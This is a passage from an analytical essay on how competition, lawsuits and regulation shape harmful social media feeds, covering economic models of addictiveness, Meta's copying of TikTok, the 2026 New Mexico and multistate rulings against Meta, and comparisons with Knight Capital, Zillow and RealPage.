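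Both could be right under the earlier rule, G > r × H. Competition raises r, because unhappy users can leave for a rival. But it also raises G, because a company can take users' time from its rivals by making its feed harder to put down. Suppose a harmful change earns a platform $10 million, of which $8 million comes from its only rival. If both platforms adopt it, the $8 million each takes from the other cancels out, so each gains only $2 million, while both sets of users bear the harm.

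### Too few rivals, or too many

Cooper and Arnao argue that the problem is too little competition. A large platform attracts new users because their friends are there, and it has more data for predicting clicks and targeting adverts. People may therefore join it even if they prefer a smaller rival's design. The company can't raise the price of a free service, so it tries to raise what advertisers will pay. Cooper and Arnao think platforms would have to design for users instead if users had many good substitutes.

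TikTok's success poses a problem for this argument. It arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly American users by early 2025. Cooper and Arnao reply that TikTok also sells adverts, so it competed by predicting engagement better. They compare it to a new brand of potato chips, which does little for someone who wants salad. This is a fair description of what happened, but if a successful new rival makes no difference because it earns money in the same way, then how platforms earn money matters more than how many there are.

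A 2026 BBC investigation gathered testimony for the opposite view. In a version carried by MyJoyOnline, a Meta engineer says senior managers told him to allow more "borderline" content, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories, to compete with TikTok. He believed they did so because the share price had fallen. According to Ground News' *TikTok and Meta risked safety to win algorithm arms race whistleblowers say*, Meta put 700 staff on Reels, its copy of TikTok's video feed, while refusing to let safety teams hire specialists. Meta denies deliberately amplifying harmful content for money. The engineer's account is direct evidence of motive, but it comes from one person, and a monopolist's managers would also worry about a falling share price.

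A platform can lead people to overuse it even when it has no rivals. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2025) models a single platform that sells adverts. The platform shows the most popular creators' posts even to people who don't care about the topic, because the prospect of a huge audience makes those creators work harder. Their better posts keep interested viewers watching through more adverts, and viewers spend more time on the platform than is best for them. Excessive use therefore doesn't, by itself, show that there is too much or too little competition.

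### When a second platform makes both worse

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, work out when competition helps users and when it hurts them. In their model, each company chooses its service's *addictiveness*, d. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but each extra minute on it is more tempting once someone has joined. The user sees how addictive each service is, decides which ones to join, and then divides a limited amount of attention among them. Companies earn more when they get more attention.

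In one of their examples, a user who spends attention a on a platform gets a benefit of

1 − e^(−(a − d))

and gives up 0.5 for each unit of attention, because they could have done something else with it. Suppose the user has only 0.5 units to spend. With a single platform, they spend all of it even if d is zero. The company can't get any more, so it has no reason to make the service addictive. The user's net benefit is 1 − e^(−0.5) − 0.25, or about 0.143.

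Now add a second platform. If neither were addictive, the user would spend 0.25 on each and get 0.192, which is better than before because variety is worth something. But either company can take attention from the other by raising d. Both keep raising it until the user is indifferent between using both services and dropping one:

2 × (1 − e^(−(0.25 − d))) − 0.25 = 1 − e^(−(0.5 − d)) − 0.25

This gives d = 0.050 and a net benefit of 0.112. The companies still get 0.25 each, so neither has gained from the race. The user is worse off than with one platform.

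The result reverses if the user has more attention to give. With 1 unit of attention available, a monopolist lengthens the user's visits by making the service more addictive, until it is barely worth joining. Two competing platforms can't go as far, because the user could drop one and keep the other.

| Attention available | Platforms | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One | 0 | 0.143 |
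| 0.5 | Two | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 1 | One | 0.307 | 0 |
| 1 | Two | 0.163 | 0.072 |

In this example, competition starts to help once the user has about 0.81 units to spend. The effect of competition depends on whether addictive features increase people's total time on such services or only change how they divide that time.

The result also depends on people being able to use several platforms at once. Ichihashi and Kim show that if each person could join only one, competing companies would cut addictiveness to zero to attract users. The result depends, too, on a conflict between holding attention and pleasing users. If a feature does both, competing companies offer more of it and users benefit.

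Two extensions of the model are relevant to remedies. If addictive features are expensive enough to develop, competition makes services worse no matter how much attention people have, and the companies would all earn more if they agreed to limit those features. A company might then welcome a rule that also bound its rivals. If companies charge a fixed fee and earn nothing from extra minutes, they don't make their services addictive, although users may still end up worse off after paying.

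In the experiments that paid people to leave a platform, those who left Facebook in 2020 moved roughly three quarters of the time they saved to other apps, and those who left Instagram moved all of it. This suggests that platforms compete mainly over a fairly fixed amount of phone time, which is the case where competition hurts. But the experiments only took an app away for some weeks, and making an app more addictive might cut into sleep rather than time on other apps. The model also has only one user, so it leaves out the collective trap, which makes dropping a platform harder and would let each company make its app more addictive still.

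### Competition among the people who post

Platforms also make creators compete, and the ranking rule determines what they compete on. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can attract engagement by making something good or, with less effort, by adding clickbait.

In a simple case with two creators, clickbait is free and being shown to the user is worth 1 to a creator. Each unit of quality costs the creator 1. The user's benefit and the post's engagement are

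benefit = 1 + quality − clickbait

engagement = quality + clickbait

The user leaves if the benefit falls below zero. Under engagement ranking, each creator therefore adds clickbait until the benefit is exactly zero, since a creator who added less would lose to one who added more. Better work doesn't help the user, because it only lets creators add more clickbait.

| How the platform ranks | Average quality seen | Average clickbait seen | User's benefit |
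|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Random order gives creators no reason to make an effort, yet users prefer it to engagement ranking. This result depends on all users having the same tolerance for clickbait, so that creators know exactly how much they can add. When users differ, they are sometimes better off with engagement ranking than with random order. Immorlica and colleagues also construct a case with varied users in which ranking by quality produces more engagement than ranking by engagement, because of how creators respond. An ordinary A/B test would probably miss this effect, since creators see one platform and don't make separate posts for each test group.

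Their model predicts that better posts will contain more clickbait. They checked this on Milli and colleagues' Twitter data, using an angry tone as the measure of clickbait and likes as the measure of quality. Angrier tweets in the ranked feed got more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13. This result is also weak support for the model because people may "like" a tweet because it is angry.

Competition among creators isn't harmful in itself. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) shows that if the platform can observe quality directly, the best rule for users is to give all the exposure to the best creator, which is about as competitive as a contest can be. Real platforms can't observe quality so easily, so they use engagement as a substitute.

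### Software that shops around for the user

If people can't easily compare feeds, software might do it for them. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, model a personal agent that asks several platforms for a recommendation and picks one. Each platform describes its own item and can exaggerate. Compared with staying on one platform,

change in welfare = gain from wider choice − distortion

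The gain is what the user would get from comparing accurate descriptions, minus what the original platform provides. The distortion is the user's loss from exaggeration. If the agent never checks whether a platform's past claims were true, every platform claiming a perfect match is an equilibrium, because no platform can win more users by being the only honest one.

Suppose there are ten platforms. Items on the user's original platform are worth 0.5, items on another are worth 1, and items on the other eight are worth nothing. If the platforms described themselves accurately, an agent that always picked the best would get 1, a gain of 0.5. If all ten claim to be perfect, the agent can only pick at random and gets (0.5 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.15 on average. The distortion is 0.85, which exceeds the gain of 0.5, so the user ends up 0.35 worse off than if they had stayed on the original platform.

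An agent that remembers which platforms disappointed the user can do better, but it needs time to learn. In this example, Zheng and colleagues prove that the user gets at most 0.3 on average over the first five choices. An agent that avoids a platform after one bad experience there wastes at most eight choices on the worthless ones. After 17 choices, the user's average is at least as good as on the original platform. With more platforms, learning takes proportionally longer.

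The simulations had mixed results. In an artificial market, tracking credibility left the average user better off than on the original platform, though about a third of users were still worse off. In a market built from Amazon product data, it reduced the damage from exaggeration but did not clearly leave users better off than staying on the original platform. In another simulation, from *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), when the user's agent kept no record of outcomes, platforms that exaggerated took 73–78% of its top places, although they made up a third of the supply.

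Zheng and colleagues assume that the agent learns exactly how good an item was after the user consumes it. That is plausible for headphones. For a feed, the agent might know only that the user watched to the end, and it would mistake engagement for quality, as the party host did with the potato chips. Comparing more platforms would then help it find the most engaging feed sooner, even if another feed were better for the user.

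### What TikTok's rivals did

The best record of how platforms responded to TikTok comes from the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) attempt to break up Meta. The FTC sued in 2020, alleging that Meta had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta after a six-week trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) quotes extensively from internal evidence.

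Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, copying TikTok to keep its users from leaving. YouTube added a similar feed called Shorts. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". By January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends.

Meta measured the effect by withholding Reels from a control group. Instagram users with Reels spent 48% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it, so each visit was roughly a third longer. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer visits by fewer people are a warning sign that a feed works on impulse. Reels didn't produce that pattern, but more frequent visits could also reflect a stronger habit. The test couldn't show how much of the extra time came from TikTok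 and how much from sleep or homework.

Boasberg made the revealed-preference argument, treating the extra time as evidence that users wanted Reels. Users said in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends, but when Facebook raised or cut the number of those posts by 20%, time spent hardly changed. Time spent is good evidence of which apps compete with each other, which was the question in the case, but much weaker evidence that the competition left people better off.

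Users did get one clear benefit. Meta showed fewer adverts on Reels than elsewhere, giving up revenue in the short term, and the FTC itself attributed this to stronger competition in short video. Users notice adverts at once, so a rival can win them over by showing fewer.

The copying seems to have worked as a defence. EMARKETER put American adults' average time on Facebook and Instagram at 38 minutes a day and expected it to stay there through 2027, while TikTok slipped from 19 minutes to 18. Meta responded quickly to its rivals, but mostly by making its feeds more like theirs.

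### What users did when TikTok disappeared

When India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians immediately spent more than 60% more time on Facebook and roughly doubled their use of Instagram, compared with estimates of their use without the ban, according to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*. When TikTok briefly went dark in the United States in January 2025, the largest share of the time people had spent there went to Facebook, according to the judge, quoted in Tech Policy Press.

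Meta also paid participants in a 6,000-person experiment $4 for each hour they cut from their Facebook or Instagram use. Those paid to cut back on Facebook moved more of their time to YouTube than to any other app, followed by Instagram and TikTok.

These results count against the claim that users have nowhere else to go. People changed apps within hours, even though they couldn't take their TikTok history and followers with them. Bloomberg Government reports that Meta's share of the market was below half by time spent. But in each case something other than the quality of the feed made people leave, and they mostly moved to another engagement-ranked feed, so the evidence doesn't show that users switch to punish a platform for harm.

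The FTC gave another reason to think users were stuck: they kept using Meta's apps even though their opinion of the company had fallen for years. One of Meta's own studies found that user sentiment had no consistent effect on posting, commenting or advertising revenue. Boasberg accepted the company's explanation that such surveys mostly track news coverage. If so, bad publicity about a feed's harms may lower people's opinion of the company without reducing its revenue much.

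### Services that offered something different

A few services have tried to compete by offering a different kind of feed. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, shows posts newest first. Its founder, Eugen Rochko, reported that it grew from about 300,000 monthly users to 2.5 million in the weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. By early January 2023, it had lost more than a quarter of those users.

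Bluesky lets people choose among feeds, including a newest-first feed and feeds designed by other users. It passed 20 million accounts in November 2024, just after the US presidential election, and 40 million about a year later. The number of accounts is an imperfect measure because many people sign up and leave. Daily activity during 2025 fell well below its November 2024 peak. Still, Bluesky has lasted longer and grown larger than most challengers to Twitter.

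Neither case is good evidence about demand for gentler ranking. Many people joined because they disliked Musk or his politics, and they might have joined a service with an engagement-ranked feed just as readily. Threads, which Meta launched in July 2023 with a ranked feed, gained 100 million sign-ups in five days by letting people bring their Instagram accounts. This suggests that contacts mattered more to its early growth than the order of posts.

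BeReal is a closer test of demand for less compulsive use. It prompts people once a day to take a photo of whatever they are doing, and originally gave them little reason to stay afterwards. The research firm Apptopia estimated that its daily users fell from about 15 million in October 2022 to under 6 million the following March, though BeReal said it had many more. Voodoo, a French games company, still paid €500 million for it in 2024. People may have tired of the photos rather than the restraint, but short visits also leave a service little time to sell adverts or form a habit.

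Charging a fee would avoid that problem, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model, but few people seem willing to pay. Meta had to offer Europeans a version of its apps without adverts, from €5.99 a month, and fewer than 0.01% of users took it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. That subscription removed adverts, which most people don't mind much. Demand might be higher for a feed that wasted less of their time, but no large platform has tested that.

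### What would let competition punish harm

A harmful feed will lose users to rivals only if those users can tell that it is harmful. They can do this with adverts and clickbait, but compulsive use is harder to judge. People are aware of it, and Allcott and colleagues found that they predict their own use quite accurately. But they can't easily tell whether another app would be better for them, and when Reels, Shorts and TikTok are nearly identical, it probably wouldn't be. Comparison would be easier if every platform had to report an independent measure in the same way, such as how many of its users regret the time they spent on it.

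Switching also has to be easy. For videos by strangers it already is, as the Indian ban showed, and this has weakened the lock-in that Cooper and Arnao describe. Switching is still hard for anything that depends on friends. The average student in Bursztyn and colleagues' study wanted $55 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, although TikTok is supposed to be the app where friends matter least. But people who move easily between apps usually keep several installed, and in Ichihashi and Kim's model that sets off the race for attention.

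Portable contacts would most help new services that people use to keep up with friends. TikTok already encourages people to import their lists of Facebook and Instagram friends, and Mastodon lets them take their followers from one server to another. But a list of friends is of limited use if those friends aren't on the new service. Interoperability would let people on different services see each other's posts, so one person could move to a service with a different ranking without losing touch or waiting for everyone else to leave. That would weaken the collective trap, but it would help a service with a more compulsive feed just as much as one with a gentler feed.

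Even if users could judge feeds accurately and switch between them easily, competition would make companies answer only to the people who choose a feed. Someone who likes a feed full of attacks on the other party has no reason to switch, and a company that removes the attacks may lose that person to a rival, as the experiment that hid toxic posts suggested. Stronger competition can therefore reduce the returned share for harm to people outside the feed, because a company that limits this harm loses users, and the people it protects are not its customers.

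## What courts and regulators have made companies pay

People harmed by a feed they don't use can sue the company, or their state can sue for them. If either wins, the company's payment raises the returned share.

### When a penalty deters

Let p be the chance that a company will have to pay a penalty and F the penalty's size. If nothing else returns the cost of the harm, a company that weighs only money will avoid a harmful change when

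p × F > G

In the earlier example, the change earned $10 million and unhappy users cost the company $6 million, so the expected penalty must exceed $4 million to make the change unprofitable. If the company sees a one in ten chance of having to pay, the penalty must exceed $40 million, far more than the $15 million of harm. If it would pay six years later and could earn 8% a year on the money until then, the penalty must exceed about $63 million.

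Most people who suffer harm never sue, so damages that only compensate those who do are usually too small to deter companies. Punitive damages can make up some of the shortfall, and so can lawsuits that a state brings on behalf of all its residents.

A court can also order the company to change the product. That removes the gain, so a penalty no longer has to be large enough to outweigh it. But someone has to check that the company complies, and the company may find another feature that holds people's attention just as well.

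### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child won a case against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and in July Meta and YouTube appealed.

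Meta's share of the verdict is $4.2 million, about what it earned every 11 minutes in 2025. The verdict matters more as a guide to what other claims are worth, because it came from the first of more than 20 test trials and thousands of similar lawsuits are waiting. If 5,000 people each won as much from Meta, it would owe $21 billion, or $4.2 billion if only one in five of them won.

### New Mexico's jury and judge

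New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. In the first of two trial phases, a jury decided whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. It found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 who used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks. For comparison, Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024.

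In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the general public shares. Meta's lawyer argued that the case concerned only injuries to individual users. He said that if social media was a nuisance, "so are supermarkets that sell junk food" (Claims Journal's *New Mexico Seeks $3.7B, Changes to Meta Platforms in Youth Harm Trial* (2026)).

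Meta also compared itself to a polluting factory, hoping to limit what the judge could order. It argued that a court might make a factory stop its emissions and clean up the damage, but should not close it or interfere with what it produces. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and ruled against Meta. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) treats posts and adverts as the factory's product, and psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as its pollution.

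He also used the comparison to answer the objection about individual users. He found that the harm had spread to schools, hospitals and the police. School staff testified that pupils checked social media during lessons and that Instagram made fights and bullying worse. A pupil with no account still loses lesson time when a teacher has to deal with a fight that began online, and without a lawsuit Meta would pay nothing for that harm.

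Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund for reducing the harm, nearly three quarters of it for treatment. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* distinguishes this money from the jury's award, which punishes past conduct. New Mexico had asked for $3.7 billion. The judge allowed five years of spending instead of 15, refused to make Meta pay for new clinics, and reduced the amount because other companies had contributed to the harm.

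He also found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. That conclusion is firmer than the research on teenagers supports, though a civil court has to decide with the evidence it has.

Meta said it would appeal. The order applies only in New Mexico. It sets no deadline for Meta to introduce the new measures, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The order lasts five years, but time spent on appeal doesn't count toward that if Meta posts a bond to guarantee payment.

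### Why the judge left the feed alone

New Mexico wanted Meta to redesign its algorithm for children and to end autoplay and infinite scroll for them. Biedscheid ordered none of these changes, although he agreed that the features help make the platforms addictive. For many people, he wrote, it is "irresistibly compelling to start scrolling and very difficult to stop".

One of his reasons was that only Meta was in court, although other platforms use the same features. Restricting Meta alone could threaten its viability, so he thought legislators or government agencies should regulate features used across the industry. He applied the same reasoning to strict age checks, which he expected would send users to other platforms.

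The earlier example of two rivals gives this argument some support. In that example, a platform gained $10 million from a harmful feature, $8 million of it at the other platform's expense. If both platforms have the feature and a court bans it on only one, that platform loses the full $10 million, and many of its users go to the rival, which still has the feature. If a law bans it on both, each loses only $2 million.

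But if courts always reasoned this way, a harmful feature would become harder to ban as more companies adopted it. Courts don't usually let a factory go on polluting because installing a filter would raise its costs above its rivals'. Biedscheid had rejected a similar argument when deciding whether Meta was liable, ruling that other companies' contributions to the nuisance did not excuse Meta's. Meta therefore had to pay, but because of competition it could keep the features that the judge had found harmful.

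The judge might have reached the same result for his other reasons even if Meta had had no rivals. Autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations affect how people see other users' posts, so restricting them risked violating free speech law. He also found the state's requests about the algorithm too vague to enforce, and compared them to putting a factory under outside management. Narayanan had testified as an expert that Meta could optimise for users' well-being and judge its changes over longer periods. Those are sensible aims for an engineering team, but a court needs something it can check, such as a ban on using predicted comments to rank posts in children's feeds.

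Biedscheid chose measures that have less to do with the content of posts. Meta must stop most notifications to minors at night and during school hours, and hide like counts from them unless a parent agrees. Minors may spend no more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day. The like-count rule may be more effective than it sounds, because few people hid the counts when Meta left the choice to them.

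### The settlement with 47 states

A larger trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as the first of 29 states. Before the trial, Meta said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts called unlikely, if not impossible. On 26 August, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

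Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge approved the agreement with the 29 states the same day. Each state must also have its own court judgment before Meta pays that state. The Alabama Attorney General's Office called the agreement the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s.

Meta still settled for much less per resident than it had lost in New Mexico. *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) puts Minnesota's share at $214 million to $307 million, or about $37 to $53 per resident. New Mexico's two awards come to $942 million, or roughly $440 per resident. Awards at that rate in the other states would have totaled many times the settlement. The settlement was probably smaller because Meta might have won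 some trials or appeals.

The agreement limits most minors to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and blocks access between midnight and 6 a.m. It also stops notifications during school hours and restricts "like" counts. Because only a parent can raise the daily limit, it is much stricter than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which barely reduced use.

With a two-hour daily limit, a teenager who would otherwise spend four hours a day on Meta's apps sees half as many adverts, if they appear at the same rate. Making the feed harder to put down earns Meta nothing more once the teenager reaches the limit. But the limit doesn't change what the feed shows during those two hours. Meta may even have more reason to hold teenagers' attention each minute, because those who use the apps for less than two hours can still spend more time there. The limit also depends on Meta identifying minors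 accurately, and a teenager who reaches it can open TikTok instead.

Meta has to pay about 30% of the money only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make matching payments, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Meta (2026) called on both companies to do so, saying that the protections would be truly effective only if they joined.

Meta would therefore owe about $5 billion more if its two main rivals had to accept the same limits. Meta may value a common rule, as one would expect of a company in a costly competition for attention. Or it may expect its rivals to refuse, which would let it keep the $5 billion. Either way, the condition gives the states a reason to press TikTok and YouTube, and it partly addresses the problem that stopped Biedscheid from changing the feed.

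### What the settlement costs Meta

The $17.1 billion is about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or 31 days' worth. But Meta will not pay the full amount at once, and may never pay all of it.

California is guaranteed $153.6 million a year, out of a possible total of $2.2 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. The first payment was due by 26 September 2026 and the next is due in January 2027. If about 70% of the total is guaranteed, payments at that yearly rate would last ten years. Guaranteed payments to all the states together come to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

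The states must also classify at least half of the payments as restitution for tax purposes. In the United States, companies generally can't deduct fines from taxable income, but they can deduct restitution. At the 21% federal rate, deducting half of the payments would reduce their cost by about a tenth.

| How to measure the settlement | Amount | Days of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $17.1 billion | 31 |
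| Guaranteed part | $12.0 billion | 22 |
| Guaranteed part, valued today at 5% interest | $10.0 billion | 18 |
| The same, after deducting half for tax | $9.0 billion | 16 |

The last two rows assume ten equal payments. They leave out the revenue Meta loses from the limits on teenagers' use, which could matter more than the payments.

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta recorded a legal charge of $9.89 billion, which reduced its operating profit by about 43%, from $22.9 billion to $13 billion. Without the charge, operating profit would have been about 11% higher than a year earlier, instead of 37% lower.

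Meta's shares rose after it announced these results, so a manager watching the share price would have seen little sign of punishment that day. The rise doesn't prove that investors thought the penalty was trivial, because they had known about the settlement for two months and the same results showed revenue growing by 26%.

Whether the settlement satisfies the deterrence condition depends on how much Meta gained, which nobody outside the company knows. The maximum payment of $17.1 billion is about 1.7% of the roughly $1 trillion Meta took in between 2016 and 2025. If the disputed features raised its worldwide revenue by more than 1.7% over the decade, they brought in more than that payment. For comparison, hiding like counts reduced Instagram's revenue by about 1% in a test.

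That comparison probably makes the settlement look too small, because the states sued over American minors, who bring in only a fraction of Meta's revenue. The payment could well exceed what Meta earned from them. If so, it would give Meta a good reason to treat minors differently, but not to change the feed for adults.

Lawyers told The Information that Meta's settlement probably won't help the company in its remaining cases over harm to young users (*Meta's Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms*). Further penalties in those cases could eventually make the total cost much larger.

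### What European regulators can do

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates, including risks to minors and to public debate. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue, roughly equal to the guaranteed part of the American settlement.

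In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had not properly considered how these features might harm users, including children, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system. TikTok called the description of its platform false and said it would challenge the findings.

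A preliminary finding carries no fine. The company can examine the evidence, reply, and offer binding changes to end the case. If neither the reply nor the offer succeeds, the Commission can issue a final decision and impose a penalty. The Commission also issued findings on Meta in July 2026 and on TikTok again in November.

European regulators can therefore act against the features that Biedscheid left alone. They also avoid some of his difficulty with competition, because the law applies to every platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But the Commission still brings cases one company at a time, so one platform may have to change before its rivals do.

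The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, in December 2025, was €120 million against X for misleading account checkmarks and a lack of transparency, not for how it ranked posts. Fines can be lower than the law's ceiling of 6% of revenue, and a company that expects to pay 0.5% will keep many more of the features that make it money than one that expects to pay 6%. An order to remove infinite scroll would be harder to treat as a business expense than a fine.

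### Does design liability threaten lawful speech?

In the United States, a law called Section 230 protects online services from liability as the publisher of what their users post. Without it, a platform might remove any post that could lead to a lawsuit, including many lawful ones. The First Amendment separately protects speech from government restriction, and that speech can include a company's choices about what to publish.

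Critics of design liability think it lets lawsuits get around both protections. An endless feed of dull videos probably wouldn't hook anyone, so the harm from infinite scroll depends partly on the videos. A lawsuit over the scrolling may therefore punish the platform for showing people things they wanted to see. Eric Goldman, a law professor, and Mike Masnick of Techdirt were among those who worried that the New Mexico case would undermine Section 230, according to Pixel Envy's *Judge Orders Meta to Create $567M Abatement Fund for Child Harms*.

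Biedscheid answered that New Mexico was suing over features Meta had designed, not over anything its users had posted. He relied on three decisions from other courts, including one from 2021 in which a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snapchat from a claim that its speed filter and reward system encouraged dangerous behaviour. In another, from 2025, Nevada's highest court allowed a claim that TikTok had knowingly designed its app to keep children on it as long as possible. In those cases, the company's alleged duty was to make a reasonably safe product, which it could have done without removing anyone's posts.

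The third case is more closely tied to speech. TikTok's algorithm recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died after imitating it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230, which covers only other people's content, did not protect the company. But if a recommendation is the company's own expression, the First Amendment may protect it.

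This is probably why Biedscheid allowed the state to recover money for harm that the feed had helped cause, but ordered no change to how the feed selects or displays posts. Tech Policy Press's *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund* describes this as an attempt at a compromise.

His compromise reduces the danger of judges editing feeds, but it does not remove the danger to speech. A company that has paid $567 million may demote posts about eating disorders, including ones that help people recover, to avoid another lawsuit, even though no court has told it to. Product liability also makes companies in other industries more cautious, which is largely its purpose, but an overcautious ladder maker doesn't reduce what people can read.

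The appeals in Los Angeles and New Mexico could let higher courts decide the limits of what courts can impose. The settlement will not, because Meta agreed to its terms, and a company can accept restrictions that a court might have had no power to impose. But teenagers did not negotiate the agreement, and its two-hour limit applies to news and support groups as well as to posts that harm them.

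## Who bore the losses in other decisions handed to algorithms

A court may take years to make a company pay for the harm its feed causes. When a company's software trades shares or buys houses with its own money, the loss can appear the same morning or in the next quarterly accounts. Comparing feeds with other delegated decisions helps show when a delegator, the party that hands a decision to an algorithm, pays for the algorithm's mistakes. For each case, the main facts are who delegated the decision, what went wrong, who paid and how quickly the delegator changed course.

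### Trading and house buying

Knight Capital, a New Jersey financial firm, used software to send customers' share orders to the market. According to Finextra, the software malfunctioned on 1 August 2012 after Knight installed new code, and part of the problem dated from a change in 2005. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that while filling 212 small orders, the software sent millions of others in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

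Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm did not act on them, according to the SEC. Investors rescued Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with Getco. More than a year after the trading loss, the SEC fined the firm $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013), which was less than 3% of the loss.

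Zillow, an American property website, used automated price forecasts to buy and resell homes. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). The reduction equals about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter. With other costs included, the home-buying business lost $422 million (Inman, 2021).

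Zillow announced on 2 November, about a month after the quarter ended, that it was closing its home-buying business. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. It also cut a quarter of its workforce of more than 6,400. The people who had sold their homes to Zillow for too much benefited.

In both cases, the software failed to do what its owner wanted, as a feed does when it crashes, so neither is a delegation error in the sense used for feeds. Each company therefore had good reason to stop once it understood the loss, and its quick response is poor evidence of how it would have treated harm to other people.

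### Rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued the company, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords to keep rents high and that some of its features limited rent decreases.

An invented example shows how this could raise a landlord's income. A landlord lets 100 flats at $1,500 a month each. If only this landlord raises rents by 5% and ten tenants leave for cheaper buildings, its monthly income falls from $150,000 to $141,750. If nearby landlords follow the same software and raise their rents too, perhaps only two tenants leave, and its income rises to $154,350. Tenants can normally punish a landlord who charges too much by moving, but here they can't find anywhere cheaper.

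RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. It agreed to stop offering software that uses landlords' confidential data to recommend rents, according to ProPublica. It must also redesign some pricing features, accept a court-approved monitor and help the government in its case against landlords, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Rico (2025) reports that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. RealPage said the settlement gives housing providers greater certainty, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

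The court approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department and states in May 2026, although MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its summary. Several landlords have also settled. The judge approved Greystar's agreement in March, according to *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (Fowler, 2026). *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reported a final judgment covering LivCor in July.

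Another law firm, Taft, thinks landlords can carry on mostly as before (*RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*). If the allegations are true, tenants overpaid for years, and RealPage's settlement with the government returns none of that money to them.

### When nursing care should end

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide older Americans with their government-funded health benefits. UnitedHealth, the largest seller of these plans, has a subsidiary, naviHealth, with a tool called nH Predict. The tool estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, based on what happened to similar patients.

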